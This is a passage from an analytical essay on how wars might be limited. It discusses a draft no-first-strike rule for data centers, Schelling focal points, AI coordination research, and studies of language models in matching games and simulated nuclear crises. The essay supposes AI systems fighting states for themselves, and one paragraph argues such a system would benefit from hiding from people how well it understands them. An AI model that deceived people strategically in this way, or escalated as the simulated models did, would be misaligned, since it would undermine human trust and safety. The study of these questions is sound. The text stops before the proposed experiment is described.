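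Article 56 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects dams and nuclear power stations, even when they are legitimate military targets, if an attack might release water or radiation and kill many civilians. There are exceptions, such as when a nuclear power station supplies power in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to stop this. Several of the states most likely to need the rule, including the United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan, have not joined the protocol.

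Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power stations. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in 2022 after a firefight on its grounds. In June 2023 the Kakhovka dam, which Russia controlled, burst and flooded towns along the Dnipro River. Most of the published evidence points to an explosion inside the dam, though Russia blames Ukraine. International inspectors have been stationed at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022. They can report shell damage the next morning but usually do not say who fired. Still, nobody has deliberately blown up a reactor, so the rule has held in its narrowest and most frightening case.

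The digital emblem would mark a hospital's computers as protected, just as a red cross on the roof marks the building. The International Committee of the Red Cross began studying it in 2020 with university researchers in Zurich and Maryland. They propose attaching a signed digital certificate to a protected server, network or file. An intruder's software could read the certificate, confirm that a recognized authority had issued it, and leave the system alone. The designers want intruders to be able to check for the emblem without revealing who they are, because soldiers will not look for it if looking gives them away.

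The emblem would not physically or technically stop an attack. Criminals could use it to find hospitals that pay ransoms, and an army could put it on a command server, although international law already forbids such misuse of the red cross. States would also have to give the emblem legal force. Its advantage for data centers is that it can mark only some of the machines in a building. A cloud company could label those that serve a hospital and leave a defense ministry's unlabeled. Hackers could then spare the labeled machines, but a missile strike on the building could not be that selective.

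### A draft rule

A rule for data centers could borrow the list from India and Pakistan and the protection of military targets from Article 56. For two states led by humans, it might read:

1. Each January, each side gives the other a list of no more than 20 data centers, with the coordinates of a fence around each one.
2. Neither side will be the first to use explosives, projectiles or other direct force against anything inside those fences, or against power and water lines that serve only a listed site.
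3. Military use of the computers does not end the protection. Keeping weapons inside the fence does, except for air defenses.
4. If one side attacks a listed site, the other may attack one listed site of similar size. The rule then applies to both again.
5. A side that hits a listed site by mistake must admit it within 24 hours over an agreed channel, and the victim waits that long before it responds.

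With a list, both sides know exactly which buildings are off limits, while a rule covering "large AI data centers" would leave them unsure how large a building had to be. This helps the rule with the first of the five tests for a limit. The cap of 20 stops a side from listing large numbers of other facilities, such as telephone exchanges. Listing a site reveals little, because a building that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide from satellites.

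The fourth clause departs from both models, because Article 56 forbids reprisals and the India-Pakistan agreement doesn't cover them. Ukraine's "mirror-like" response shows why the clause may help. Everyone could see what the October strikes were retaliating for, but they were five attacks on several of Russia's most important sites, and a Russian general could easily have counted them as a new offensive. The clause's limit of "one site of similar size" would at least give both sides the same number to expect.

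### Where the draft would break

**Shared military and civilian use** is the hardest case. If the rule made an exception for military use, it would protect almost nothing, since Iran and Russia both justified their strikes by saying that the data centers served the enemy's forces. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) likewise blames American policy for making the Gulf sites serve the U.S. military. The draft therefore protects military computing too, but this has serious drawbacks. A commander would have to spare the computers that choose targets for the missiles hitting his troops. His enemy would also move as much military work as possible into protected data centers, just as an army might park its trucks beside a hospital. The more the war depended on those computers, the more each side would gain by breaking the rule, and the rule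 would fail, as any limit would, once a single strike might win the war.

Two states might still accept this rule if they depended on their listed sites about equally and neither thought it could destroy most of the other's in one night. Iran would have gained very little from such a rule in March, because it had few comparable data centers for the United States to spare. The draft also wouldn't work for a site like Sasovo. A drone aimed at the machine-tool plant there could miss by a couple of hundred meters and break the rule, so the rule would in effect protect the plant too. Each side would have to refuse to list sites with such neighbors, or accept that the other will ignore the protected boundary.

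A rule protecting data centers would also have to specify which **power lines** and power stations it covers. The October attack on Sberbank's data center at Balakovo also targeted energy infrastructure next to it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* (2026). Protecting every line and station that feeds a listed site would put much of the national grid off limits, and an enemy that wanted to stop arms factories would not agree to that. But if the rule covered none of them, an attacker could cut the data center's power and claim to have kept its promise. Something similar has happened at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, where the reactors have remained intact but fighting has cut outside power at least ten times, once for about a month, and the plant has had to run its cooling on diesel generators.

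The draft protects only lines that serve a listed site alone, a compromise that is easy to see on a map. It would give owners a reason to build their own power plants on site, as some AI companies already do for other reasons. An attack on the public grid would then leave the data center running, which is good for the rule, but the neighboring town would lose power.

**Cooling** is simpler, because most of the equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, inside the fence. Some sites also draw water from a city's supply, which the draft would not protect. Cyberattacks are a larger gap, because an intruder who stops the pumps can force thousands of chips to shut down within minutes. The draft permits this deliberately, to leave network sabotage available to rivals who would otherwise use missiles. The chips usually switch themselves off before they burn, but if an intruder found a way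 to destroy them, the owner would probably consider the rule broken, whatever its wording.

The draft omits chip factories. This hardly matters for a short war. If chips last five years and a side can no longer replace them, it loses about a fifth of its computing power each year, or about a tenth in a six-month war. In a longer war, a side without a supply of chips would know that it was getting weaker every month, which would give it a reason to attack the enemy's data centers while it still could.

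Adding chip factories to the off-limits list would involve other governments. The most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and on which American AI companies depend. In a war over the island, China would be promising not to bomb factories it hoped to capture, and the United States would be asking for protection of factories it might prefer destroyed if China took them. The two countries could more easily list the factories on their own soil, but this would favor whichever had built more by then.

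The draft assumes that both parties are states. A group of AI systems acting for itself would have to tell a state where its computers are, and it might not survive losing them. The agreement would protect those computers if the state kept to it, but a state that broke it would already have a list of targets. The group could list a few sites and hide the rest, as India and Pakistan may have done, but this would protect it only if the hidden computers were small or scattered enough to go unnoticed.

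## Finding the same line without a shared culture

The draft rule for data centers puts the protected coordinates in writing. Without a signed agreement, each enemy must work out alone where the other will stop, and Schelling thought the answer depended partly on "who the people are." In his example, only a mathematician would look for a partner at a field's center of gravity. Human leaders on opposite sides of a war would at least share maps, calendars and some history. A group of AI systems acting for itself might share much less with its enemy.

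Two of Schelling's simplest puzzles show that an answer can be obvious for very different reasons. He asked people to write down any positive number, with a prize if they all wrote the same one, and more chose 1 than any other number. Because 1 is the smallest positive whole number in every system of counting, even a stranger to Earth might guess it. He also asked people to name an amount of money, and all but three of the answers were powers of ten. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, and a player used to counting in twos might find 1,048,576, which is 2^20, rounder than a million. Two of the three other answers were $64 and $64,000, which a stranger to Earth would have no way to guess because they were the top prizes on an American radio quiz and its television successor.

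### Options that only one side can describe

In the 1990s, the economist Michael Bacharach developed variable frame theory, in which players can choose only among options they can describe. A player's frame is the set of features that come to mind, such as color or size, and two players looking at the same things may have different frames. Someone who has not noticed that one wooden block in a pile has a wavy grain cannot decide to pick "the wavy one," though he might pick it up by accident.

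Suppose ten blocks lie on a table, and two players win a prize if they pick the same one. Everybody notices that two blocks are red and eight are blue, but only some people notice that one of the blue blocks has a wavy grain. Players who miss the grain should pick a red block, since two players who do so will match half the time. A player who sees the grain could instead pick the wavy block, which is unique, but this works only if the other player has seen the grain too. If the chance of that is *v*, and everyone who sees the grain picks the wavy block, a player who picks it wins with probability *v*. This is a better plan than everyone picking red only if *v* is above one half.

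An AI system may notice much that its enemy misses. It might work out that losing one power station would split a country's grid in two, and regard that station as the obvious place to stop. But the station can't serve as a shared limit if the enemy's generals have never looked at the grid that way. The more perceptive side has to set aside much of what it notices and look for a stopping point that the other side will also have noticed.

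Vincent Crawford, who later ran the skyscraper experiment, and Hans Haller studied a different difficulty in *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990). Their players can see every option but have no common names for them. In a simple version, two people stand in a round room with three identical doors, evenly spaced around the wall. In each round, both choose a door, see what the other chose, and win if they chose the same one. At first they can only guess, with a one in three chance of matching. If they match, they can return to that door every time. If they don't, only one door remains that neither has tried, so both can choose it in the second round and be certain to match.

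With only two doors, the players have tried both between them after a failed round. Each must then stay or switch, and they match only if exactly one of them switches, so they have a 50% chance of matching in every round. They need two rounds on average, compared with about 1.7 with three doors.

The players have built a small vocabulary out of their own moves. Enemies could do the same in the opening days of a war. If one side attacks ports and the other attacks railways, both can recognize the category of things neither has touched, whatever each calls it. But the first round of a war kills people, and Schelling doubted that enemies could count on a second try. Several kinds of target would probably also remain untouched, which would make coordinating harder than it is with one unused door.

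Players in recognizably different positions have another way to match after a failure. They can adopt a rule such as "go where the host went." A state and an AI system are very different, which Goldstein treats as an obstacle to limits, but here the asymmetry would help because each side could tell the two roles apart. They would still have to work out whose lead to follow.

### The lever that pays less

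*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at Facebook, treats the lack of shared names as a problem for AI training. In its example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of nine levers scores 1, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. The levers have no labels that both players know, so nothing distinguishes the nine better ones from each other. If both players try for the higher score, each has to pick one of the nine at random. They match one time in nine, so their expected score is about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, so two players who both look for it are certain to match.

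The odd lever can be the better choice even when the other player probably won't choose it. Suppose the other player chooses it with probability *p* and otherwise picks at random from the nine identical levers. Then the odd lever is worth 0.9*p* on average, and each of the nine is worth (1 − *p*)/9, so the odd lever is better when *p* is above about 11 percent. Even if a match on it were worth only 0.12, two players would do slightly better by agreeing on it than by guessing among the rest. Greater intelligence would not change this, since nobody can reason out which of the identical levers a stranger will pull.

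AI agents often learn such games through self-play, in which they practice with copies of themselves. Agents trained this way settled on a lever that paid 1 and always matched the partners they had trained with. But separate training runs settled on different levers, so the agents failed completely when Hu and colleagues paired them across runs. The researchers' alternative, other-play, shuffles the levers differently for each agent during training, so one agent's fourth lever may be its partner's seventh. An agent then gains nothing by favoring a lever for its number, and it learns to pull the odd lever.

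The same thing happened on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from each other. Agents trained by self-play scored about 24 out of 25 with their usual partners but 2.5 with agents that had learned the game separately. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a color to tell its partner to discard a card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play a different card. Other-play raised the score between separately trained agents to 15.3, or to 22.1 when combined with another training method. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

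So being AI is not enough to give two systems a shared culture. The Hanabi agents had learned the same game by the same method, and differed only in the design of their networks and the random numbers used in training. If rival powers develop their military systems in private, with each system training against copies of itself, those systems could end up just as foreign to each other.

Other-play is not a ready-made solution for enemies. The designers of the lever-pulling agents want the same outcome and can agree on a training method beforehand, even if they cannot agree on a lever. Hu and colleagues also had to tell the algorithm what was interchangeable, which in Hanabi meant the five colors. In a war, the sides may disagree about which things are interchangeable. One might see ten data centers as equivalent, while the other sees nine commercial sites and one that trains weapons. *A New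 Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) defines the problem of coordinating without labels more exactly and describes the 2020 argument that other-play is the best method as only an informal proof.

### Which lines would survive without names

The lever game suggests testing the candidate lines by removing every name and custom, so that no weapon, country or building has a familiar label, and seeing which lines are still the odd ones out.

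Zero is an easy limit for two sides to find without a shared culture. Ten bombs is a round number only to people who count in tens, and a one-ton limit depends on how people measure weight, but no bombs is the same in every system. So Schelling's preference for all-or-nothing limits has a basis beyond human habit. All four candidate lines are limits of zero, though the two sides might still disagree about what each one covers.

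| | What an observer without human customs could find | What depends on custom or values |
|---|---|---|
| **Digital against physical attack** | A bomb brings its own energy, while code misdirects energy already in the target | Whether a generator wrecked by code counts as a digital attack |
| **Machines against people** | People are living things and machines are not | Whether the death of a person is the greater loss |
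| **Borders** | Coastlines, large rivers and mountain ranges | Lines that treaties draw across open ground |
| **No first strike on data centers** | Large concentrations of chips and electricity | How big a site must be, and who owns what runs there |

The line against nuclear weapons is easier to find without a shared culture than any of the four, because the category has a physical definition. Even the smallest nuclear warheads get their energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, while ordinary explosives get it from chemical reactions. An AI system that knew any physics would almost certainly notice this difference, though Goldstein doubts that it would see nuclear weapons as a special danger. Whether it would consider the difference a good place to stop depends on what it stood to lose.

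Some lines that look natural are set by custom. The atmosphere thins out gradually, so no sharp physical boundary marks the edge of space. By the most common convention, space begins at 100 kilometers, a round number in the metric system, while the American military puts the edge at 50 miles, or about 80 kilometers.

### Landmarks, hydrogen and cell walls

Animals often settle on obvious boundaries without maps or treaties, which gives some hope that unlike minds could do the same. In a 1999 study, Perri Eason and colleagues laid wooden rods on the ground where male cicada-killer wasps held territories, and wasps began to use the rods as boundaries. In *Landmarks in Territory Partitioning* (2003), Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and Eldridge Adams used a game-theoretic model of two animals dividing a space to examine whether such a convention could be stable.

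Suppose, as in the earlier example of two evenly matched states, that the land is worth 100 and each animal can expect 40 from fighting over it. Both are better off accepting a landmark that gives one of them 45 and the other 55. If the landmark gave one animal only 35, that animal would do better to fight. The landmark can be somewhat unfair, as in the experiments with discs on a grid, as long as neither animal's share falls short of an even split by more than its cost of fighting.

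The wasps show that neighbors can coordinate without culture when they have other things in common. Two wasps of the same species have the same eyes and nervous systems, an advantage that a state and an AI system would not have.

Astronomers looking for signals from other civilizations can assume even less shared culture. A civilization that wanted to be noticed would have to choose a frequency, and a listener would have to guess it. In 1959, the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed the radio frequency that hydrogen emits, at a wavelength of 21 centimeters. Hydrogen is the most common element in the universe, so astronomers anywhere should know the frequency. Schelling cited the proposal as an example of a focal point.

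The astronomer Jason Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, looked for meeting points in the constants of physics instead. He began with the units Max Planck devised in 1900 from constants such as the speed of light. Planck expected them to make sense even to "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures." Light at the frequency these units give would have far too much energy to cross space, so Wright repeatedly multiplied the frequency by the fine-structure constant, a pure number, about 1/137, that describes the strength of electromagnetism. After fifteen multiplications, the frequency falls to 26.2 gigahertz, which many radio telescopes can receive.

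Boundaries are another candidate for common ground. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argued that game theory and bargaining theory lack the concept of a boundary between a living system and its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, skin, a fence or a national border. He regards respect for such boundaries as a natural norm even among very unlike agents. The idea is appealing because anything that acts for itself has to keep some control over what enters and leaves it. Two parties without shared customs could then recognize each other's boundaries, because each would have its own.

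For an AI system, the closest thing to a skin may be the passwords and encryption keys that control access to it. That boundary is sharp, since an intruder either gets in or doesn't. It suggests a limit of "no entry into the other side's systems," but governments already violate that limit constantly by spying. That limit is also stricter than any of the four candidate lines and would rule out digital war altogether.

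### Too many natural answers

Wright saw no very strong argument that his frequencies were better than the ones other astronomers had already proposed. Physicists write Planck's constant in two ways that differ by a factor of 2π, and switching between them changes his whole list of frequencies. He could also have used the electric charge of a quark, which is a third of an electron's, or multiplied by some number other than the fine-structure constant. He adds that observational astronomers would probably prefer frequencies that nature actually emits, such as hydrogen's, while theoretical physicists would prefer frequencies built from constants. If scientists on the same planet disagree about which frequencies are obvious, an alien civilization may well have a different idea again.

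Natural boundaries are ambiguous as limits because they are nested. A person's cells have membranes, their body has skin, their house has walls and their country has a border. An AI system running on rented servers might treat its own software as the boundary, while the company that owns the building would choose its fence and the host government would choose its border. Each is a natural choice, so an enemy deciding where to stop needs to know which one is meant.

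Wright's remedy is to transmit on many frequencies at once, so that the listener needs to guess only one of them. A side in a war could improve the chance of a match in the same way, by sparing cities, neutral countries and data centers at first and seeing which of these limits the enemy also observed. But each extra limit takes away a military option, whereas adding frequencies only requires more power. A wrong guess also matters less in astronomy, because the astronomer loses only some telescope time and can try again the next night. The search has produced good ideas about finding common ground, but nobody has yet found such a signal, so there is no evidence that these ideas work.

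### When people misjudge each other

Human groups already disagree about what stands out. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, had more than 1,000 people, mostly in India or the United States, play an online game in pairs. Each player chose one of three outcomes, and the pair earned nothing unless both chose the same one. One outcome paid each player 30 cents, and the other two paid 20 cents to one player and 50 to the other, according to the press release *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014). Most players chose the equal split. Players in India were more likely than Americans to choose an unequal one, sometimes even when it gave them only 20 cents.

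Settling for 20 cents is the better choice if a player thinks his partner is more than one and a half times as likely to go for the 50 as for the equal split. Players predicted their partners' choices more accurately, matched more often and earned more when the partner came from their own population. Each group expected the other to play as its own members did, so Indian players expected Americans to choose unequal splits. Matthew Jackson said that players projected their own culture onto the other group and weren't necessarily aware of the difference.

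This kind of mistake can do more harm than ordinary doubt. In the limited-war game, a side holds back if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that its enemy will too. A government that knows it does not understand its enemy may wait for better evidence before relying on a line. One that projects its own customs may be 90 percent sure that its enemy will respect a line the enemy has never thought of. It will then hold back alone and see the enemy's next ordinary attack as a betrayal.

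Jackson and Xing also prompted some players to choose an unequal outcome, and the prompt had a stronger effect in India than in the United States. A mediator who suggests the same line to two enemies may therefore influence one more than the other. But some differences between groups won't carry over to other situations. *Collectivism-individualism* found that Chinese players coordinated better than Israeli players, but cautions that this may partly reflect the games they played.

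People can also disagree about what a failed attempt to cooperate means. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes an experiment by the economists Benjamin Brooks, Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey, in which 122 high-caste and low-caste men in ten Indian villages repeatedly played a stag hunt. The game has the same structure as the limited-war game. After cooperating with a partner who didn't, and so getting the worst payoff, high-caste men were 29 percentage points less likely than low-caste men to keep trying, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is it harder for high-caste men to coordinate?* (2014). The researchers suggest that high-caste men took the loss as an insult.

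Crawford and Haller's players recover from a mismatch in the first round because both use it to decide what to do next. An enemy that feels insulted by a mismatch may not try again to coordinate. AI systems might do better than people, since they need not have a sense of honor. But their makers could program them to treat a single mismatch as proof of hostile intent.

### Who walks to whom

The parties don't need to share a custom if one of them knows the other's. In 2006, an American television program sent teams into New York to find each other without any prior arrangement, and they met within hours at the Empire State Building and in Times Square. Wright credits this to a shared cultural heritage that includes famous films and New Year's Eve celebrations. But a foreigner who had only read guidebooks could have gone to the same places. Language models learn from human writing and can describe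 such customs in detail, though only experiments can show whether they would make the same choices as people.

Knowing more than the other side can be a disadvantage in bargaining. Schelling tried a version of his map game in which two parachutists had to meet and neither liked walking. Player A knew where B was, B did not know where A was, and both knew this. Most B's stayed where they were, and nearly all A's walked the whole way.

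An AI system that understood human customs would be in A's position if it fought people who did not know what stood out to it. If it wanted a limited war, it would have to stop at a line that people recognized, even if another line suited it better. It would then have a reason to hide how well it understood them, because B would not expect A to do all the walking if A seemed just as lost. The system might also find the human line so unfavorable that it preferred to fight without limits, a choice the parachutists did not have.

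The people would also need to know that the AI system understood their line and wanted to stop there. The B's could safely stay put because Schelling had told them that A knew where they were. Leaders who doubted either point about the AI system would have little reason to hold back while they waited to find out.

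## What tests of current AI models show

Researchers can have language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play Schelling's matching games to check whether the models choose the same answers as each other and as people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first large-scale test of this kind, with more than 20 models. They reused two sets of 14 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

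Each question offers a short list, such as five times of the week, and comes with one of three instructions. Under "pick", players simply choose an option. Under "guess", they try to name the option a partner would choose. Under "coordinate", both players score only if they choose the same option. The experimenters told each model that its partner was another language model, and ran every question 90 times with the options in three different orders.

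### Measuring agreement

The coordination index is the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *n* players answer and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1).

Suppose ten players have five options, and six choose the first, two the second and two the third. The sum is 6 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 34, and *n*(*n* − 1) is 90, so the index is 34/90, or 0.38. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalized index of 1.89. Players who choose at random score about 1 on the normalized index, and a group that agrees completely scores 5, the number of options.

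The index measures agreement within a group but not which option the group agreed on, so two groups could each score 5 and never match each other.

### Shared favorites

Aharon and colleagues give these average normalized scores for people, Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Each column compares players only with others in the same group.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
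| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, guess** | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, guess** | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

With five options, the Nottingham scores mean that two people had a 24 percent chance of matching when they chose for themselves, barely above the 20 percent expected from random choice, and a 44 percent chance when they tried to match. For the Llama models, the chance was already 44 percent when asked to "pick" and rose only to 50 percent when they tried to match. Most of the models' agreement therefore comes from having the same favorites rather than from trying to match a partner, and shared favorites are no help against an enemy whose favorites are different.

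Models from different companies agree less. When the researchers pooled seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, the models still matched people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate". Two AI powers would be more likely to stop at the same line if they built on the same family of models than if they used rival families.

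### Florida, Ontario and the year 1979

The pooled models did worst on questions where the obvious answer depends on human habits. Most people who were trying to match chose Saturday night from a list that also included Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The models mostly split between two answers. When the possible prizes were champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people overwhelmingly chose money, while the models' most common answer when told to coordinate was chocolate.

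Another question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match chose Florida by a large margin, while models tended to choose whichever place came first on their list. The experimenters then advised the models to choose an option entirely different from the others. Nearly all of them chose Ontario, the only one in Canada, and under "coordinate" they matched one another about as well as people did, scoring 2.86 to people's 2.88. But a person who chose Florida would not have matched a model that chose Ontario.

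Some models used mathematical reasoning to reach answers that few people would consider. When people had to guess which year a partner would choose from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most said 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

More reasoning did not help OpenAI's open models, called GPT-oss, which can be set to reason at low, medium or high effort. Higher effort sometimes lowered the score. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to match a partner whose list is in a different order. This weakens the hope that a very capable AI system could work out by reasoning where its enemy will stop.

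### Telling a model to think like a local

Reminding the models of human culture helped much more. Aharon and colleagues told the models that they were from Nottingham, that their partner was a human from Nottingham, and that they should choose what the two of them would like to do or have. With this prompt, the models nearly always chose Saturday night, and the pooled models matched or beat people's scores in both cities. The prompt gave the models a home town and replaced their AI partner with a human one, and either change could explain some of the improvement.

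Reasoning could also mislead a model that knew obscure facts. On the question about years, the larger GPT-oss model, reasoning at high effort, often chose 1978, which few people had in mind, because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year.

These scores compare models only with other models. A mixed group of people and the larger GPT-oss model provides better evidence about a war between a human-led state and an AI system. Adding the model's answers to the human ones lowered the Nottingham "coordinate" score by 0.87, from about 2.18 to 1.31.

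If the mixed group was half human, a quarter of its pairs were two people, a quarter were two models, and half were one of each. The people scored 2.18 among themselves, and the models could hardly score below 1. For the whole group to average 1.31, the mixed pairs must have scored about 1.03 or less, which is what random choices would score. The local prompt reduced the loss to 0.49. On the Amsterdam questions, it reduced the loss from 0.54 to 0.09, so the models could sometimes find the human answer when they knew whose answer to look for.

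Models may also favor a different kind of option than people do. The researchers used another AI model to classify answers to the Nottingham questions, and found that the larger GPT-oss model leaned toward options that were central in some way, while people relied on several different cues. Schelling's all-or-nothing limits, such as neither side dropping any bombs, are at the end of a scale. An AI system with a strong preference for the middle might look for a moderate number instead, though nobody has tested this with questions about weapons.

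### Dividing a board with a human

In the bargaining game, the players' interests partly conflict. Discs of different values lie on a nine-by-nine board, and each player has a home square. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses 20 percent of that value.

On one board, giving each disc to the nearer player splits the value six to six. The larger GPT-oss model usually played this way when its answers were paired with university students' recorded choices. Over ten games, the model and a student earned a combined average of about 61 points, compared with 51 for two students. Two players who each claimed every disc would have lost about 42 points.

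The small penalty makes this cooperation more impressive. Take a disc worth 10, and let *q* be the chance that the other player gives it up:

- claiming it is worth 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*)
- giving it up is worth −2*q*, because both players lose 2 if each assigns it to the other

Claiming a disc is worthwhile whenever *q* is above one seventh. The model could have justified claiming many of the discs near its opponent, but it mostly left them alone. Even when the experimenters told it to maximize its own payoff, its average fell only slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3.

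The result fits the earlier disc experiments with people and gives some support to the idea that borders could limit a war, at least when the division is reasonably fair.

Aharon and colleagues also gave models maps of real terrain and asked them to predict where searchers had found a missing hiker. Prompts about landmarks and human movement hardly changed the average error over all 65 cases. Where the hiker had been near a salient feature such as a trail junction, the best prompt cut the error from about 2,580 meters to 2,410. This suggests that models get only a little help from features that stand out on a map, although the task tested prediction rather than coordination, since the hikers were not trying to guess where a model would look.

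### Conventions among copies

Two AI systems that don't start with a shared line might develop one through repeated contact. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 copies of a single model. In each interaction, two copies each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy was shown its last five interactions but not told that it belonged to a group.

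With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15. Groups as large as 200 also reached agreement. Some letters won more often than others, even when single copies showed no preference for them at the start. In one test with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 copies split almost evenly at first but favored M by their third interaction.

The way these copies learned would work less well between two enemies. After a mismatch, a copy nearly always switched to the letter its partner had just used. In a large group, switching helps spread the popular letter because a copy's next partner is usually someone else. Two enemies face each other again and, like the players with only two doors, miss again if both switch. The switching rates Ashery and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 imply that two copies that had just failed to match would have about a 5 percent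 chance of matching in the next round, compared with 50 percent if they tossed coins. If both switched and missed again, their chance in the third round would rise to about 53 percent, helped by the preference for M.

A convention can also be easy to overturn. The experimenters added copies that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. The share required ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. One group of Llama 3.1 copies abandoned its weaker letter without any outside push. If a large group of AI systems ran a war, an enemy that took control of a few of them might be able to change where the whole group stopped.

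All of these groups consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether rival models would reach a convention or how many rounds they would need.

### Similar answers and matching answers

Some researchers think that different companies' models have become so alike that the difference hardly matters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' answers to 100 open-ended questions and found average similarities of 71 to 82 percent between pairs of models. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the metaphors fell into two clusters.

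*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how the earlier work measured similarity. That work compared answers to the same question with answers to different questions, but answers to different questions would naturally be less alike. A harder and fairer comparison would use answers to the same question that express different ideas.

Even a sound measure of similarity would be weak evidence of coordination. "Stop at the river" and "stop at the road" are very similar sentences, but if one army followed the first and another followed the second, they would stop in different places. The matching games are better evidence because they count near misses as failures.

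### Where models stopped in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models chose their moves at the same time from a list of 30, which ran from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers.

All three models described the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as a threshold and a change in kind, but they seldom stopped there. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a nuclear weapon. The models usually stopped much higher up, just short of an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Only Gemini chose to launch such an attack, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because the simulation included random accidents that sometimes made a move more extreme than the one the player chose.

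GPT-5.2 also described narrower limits. In one game, it chose several nuclear strikes but wrote that they would hit only military targets inside the disputed territory and would avoid population centers. This limit combines two of the candidate lines, sparing people and keeping the war inside a boundary. The same turn shows that a private limit offers little protection. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, and an accident then turned the strikes into an all-out attack.

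The design of the games makes it hard to tell how far the models found these thresholds themselves. The list used names such as "Limited Nuclear Use" and "Strategic Nuclear War", which showed where the important steps were. The rules also encouraged players to cross the first nuclear threshold, because a threat against cities had its full effect on territory only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. One scenario mentioned the nuclear taboo and then told the players that all options must be considered. A model that named the nuclear threshold and crossed it may have been following these cues.

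A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much more reluctance to use nuclear weapons. It gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios, with different countries as the decision-maker. The models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model, so the threshold in this study lay between threatening and using nuclear weapons.

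The two studies also differ over a second threshold, the one between battlefield nuclear strikes and all-out nuclear war. Payne concluded that the models separated the two. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios that mentioned either a battlefield or a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, and only two of the eight models answered significantly differently. But their list of options had only one for nuclear use, so a model could not permit one kind of strike and rule out the other.

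Asking the same question again often produced a different answer. All five runs of a model produced the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent of all the escalation prompts, some runs chose a nuclear option while others did not. An enemy that had tested a copy of the same model many times would still be unsure where it would stop escalating in a real war.

Publicly stated limits may make such guesses easier. In a small sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A language model can only take a declared limit into account if its training data or prompt mentions it. This gives governments another reason to announce their limits publicly and well before a war.

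### What the tests leave out

All these models learned from human writing, including Schelling's books and probably the published results of some of the same experiments. A model that chooses Saturday night may be repeating what people have written about weekends. AI systems that learned mainly by trial and error in simulated wars might not share that background, and could understand each other as poorly as the Hanabi agents did.

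The models had only game points at stake. None of them risked losing the computers it ran on, and no human leader had to decide whether to trust a model's guess about the enemy. Jensen and colleagues add that a model in real use, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the basic version they tested. Most of the models in the matching games date from 2024 and 2025, and more capable ones have replaced them.

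The nuclear simulations also left out most of the relevant choices. The list of 30 moves contained no cyberattacks or attacks on data centers, so the models could not choose to stop at the line between digital and physical attack or to spare each other's compute.

### An experiment on the four lines

A direct test would put people and models in the position of Schelling's commanders. Each player would read about a war between two AI powers, with a description of both sides' people, borders, power supplies and data centers. The experiment could then run as follows:

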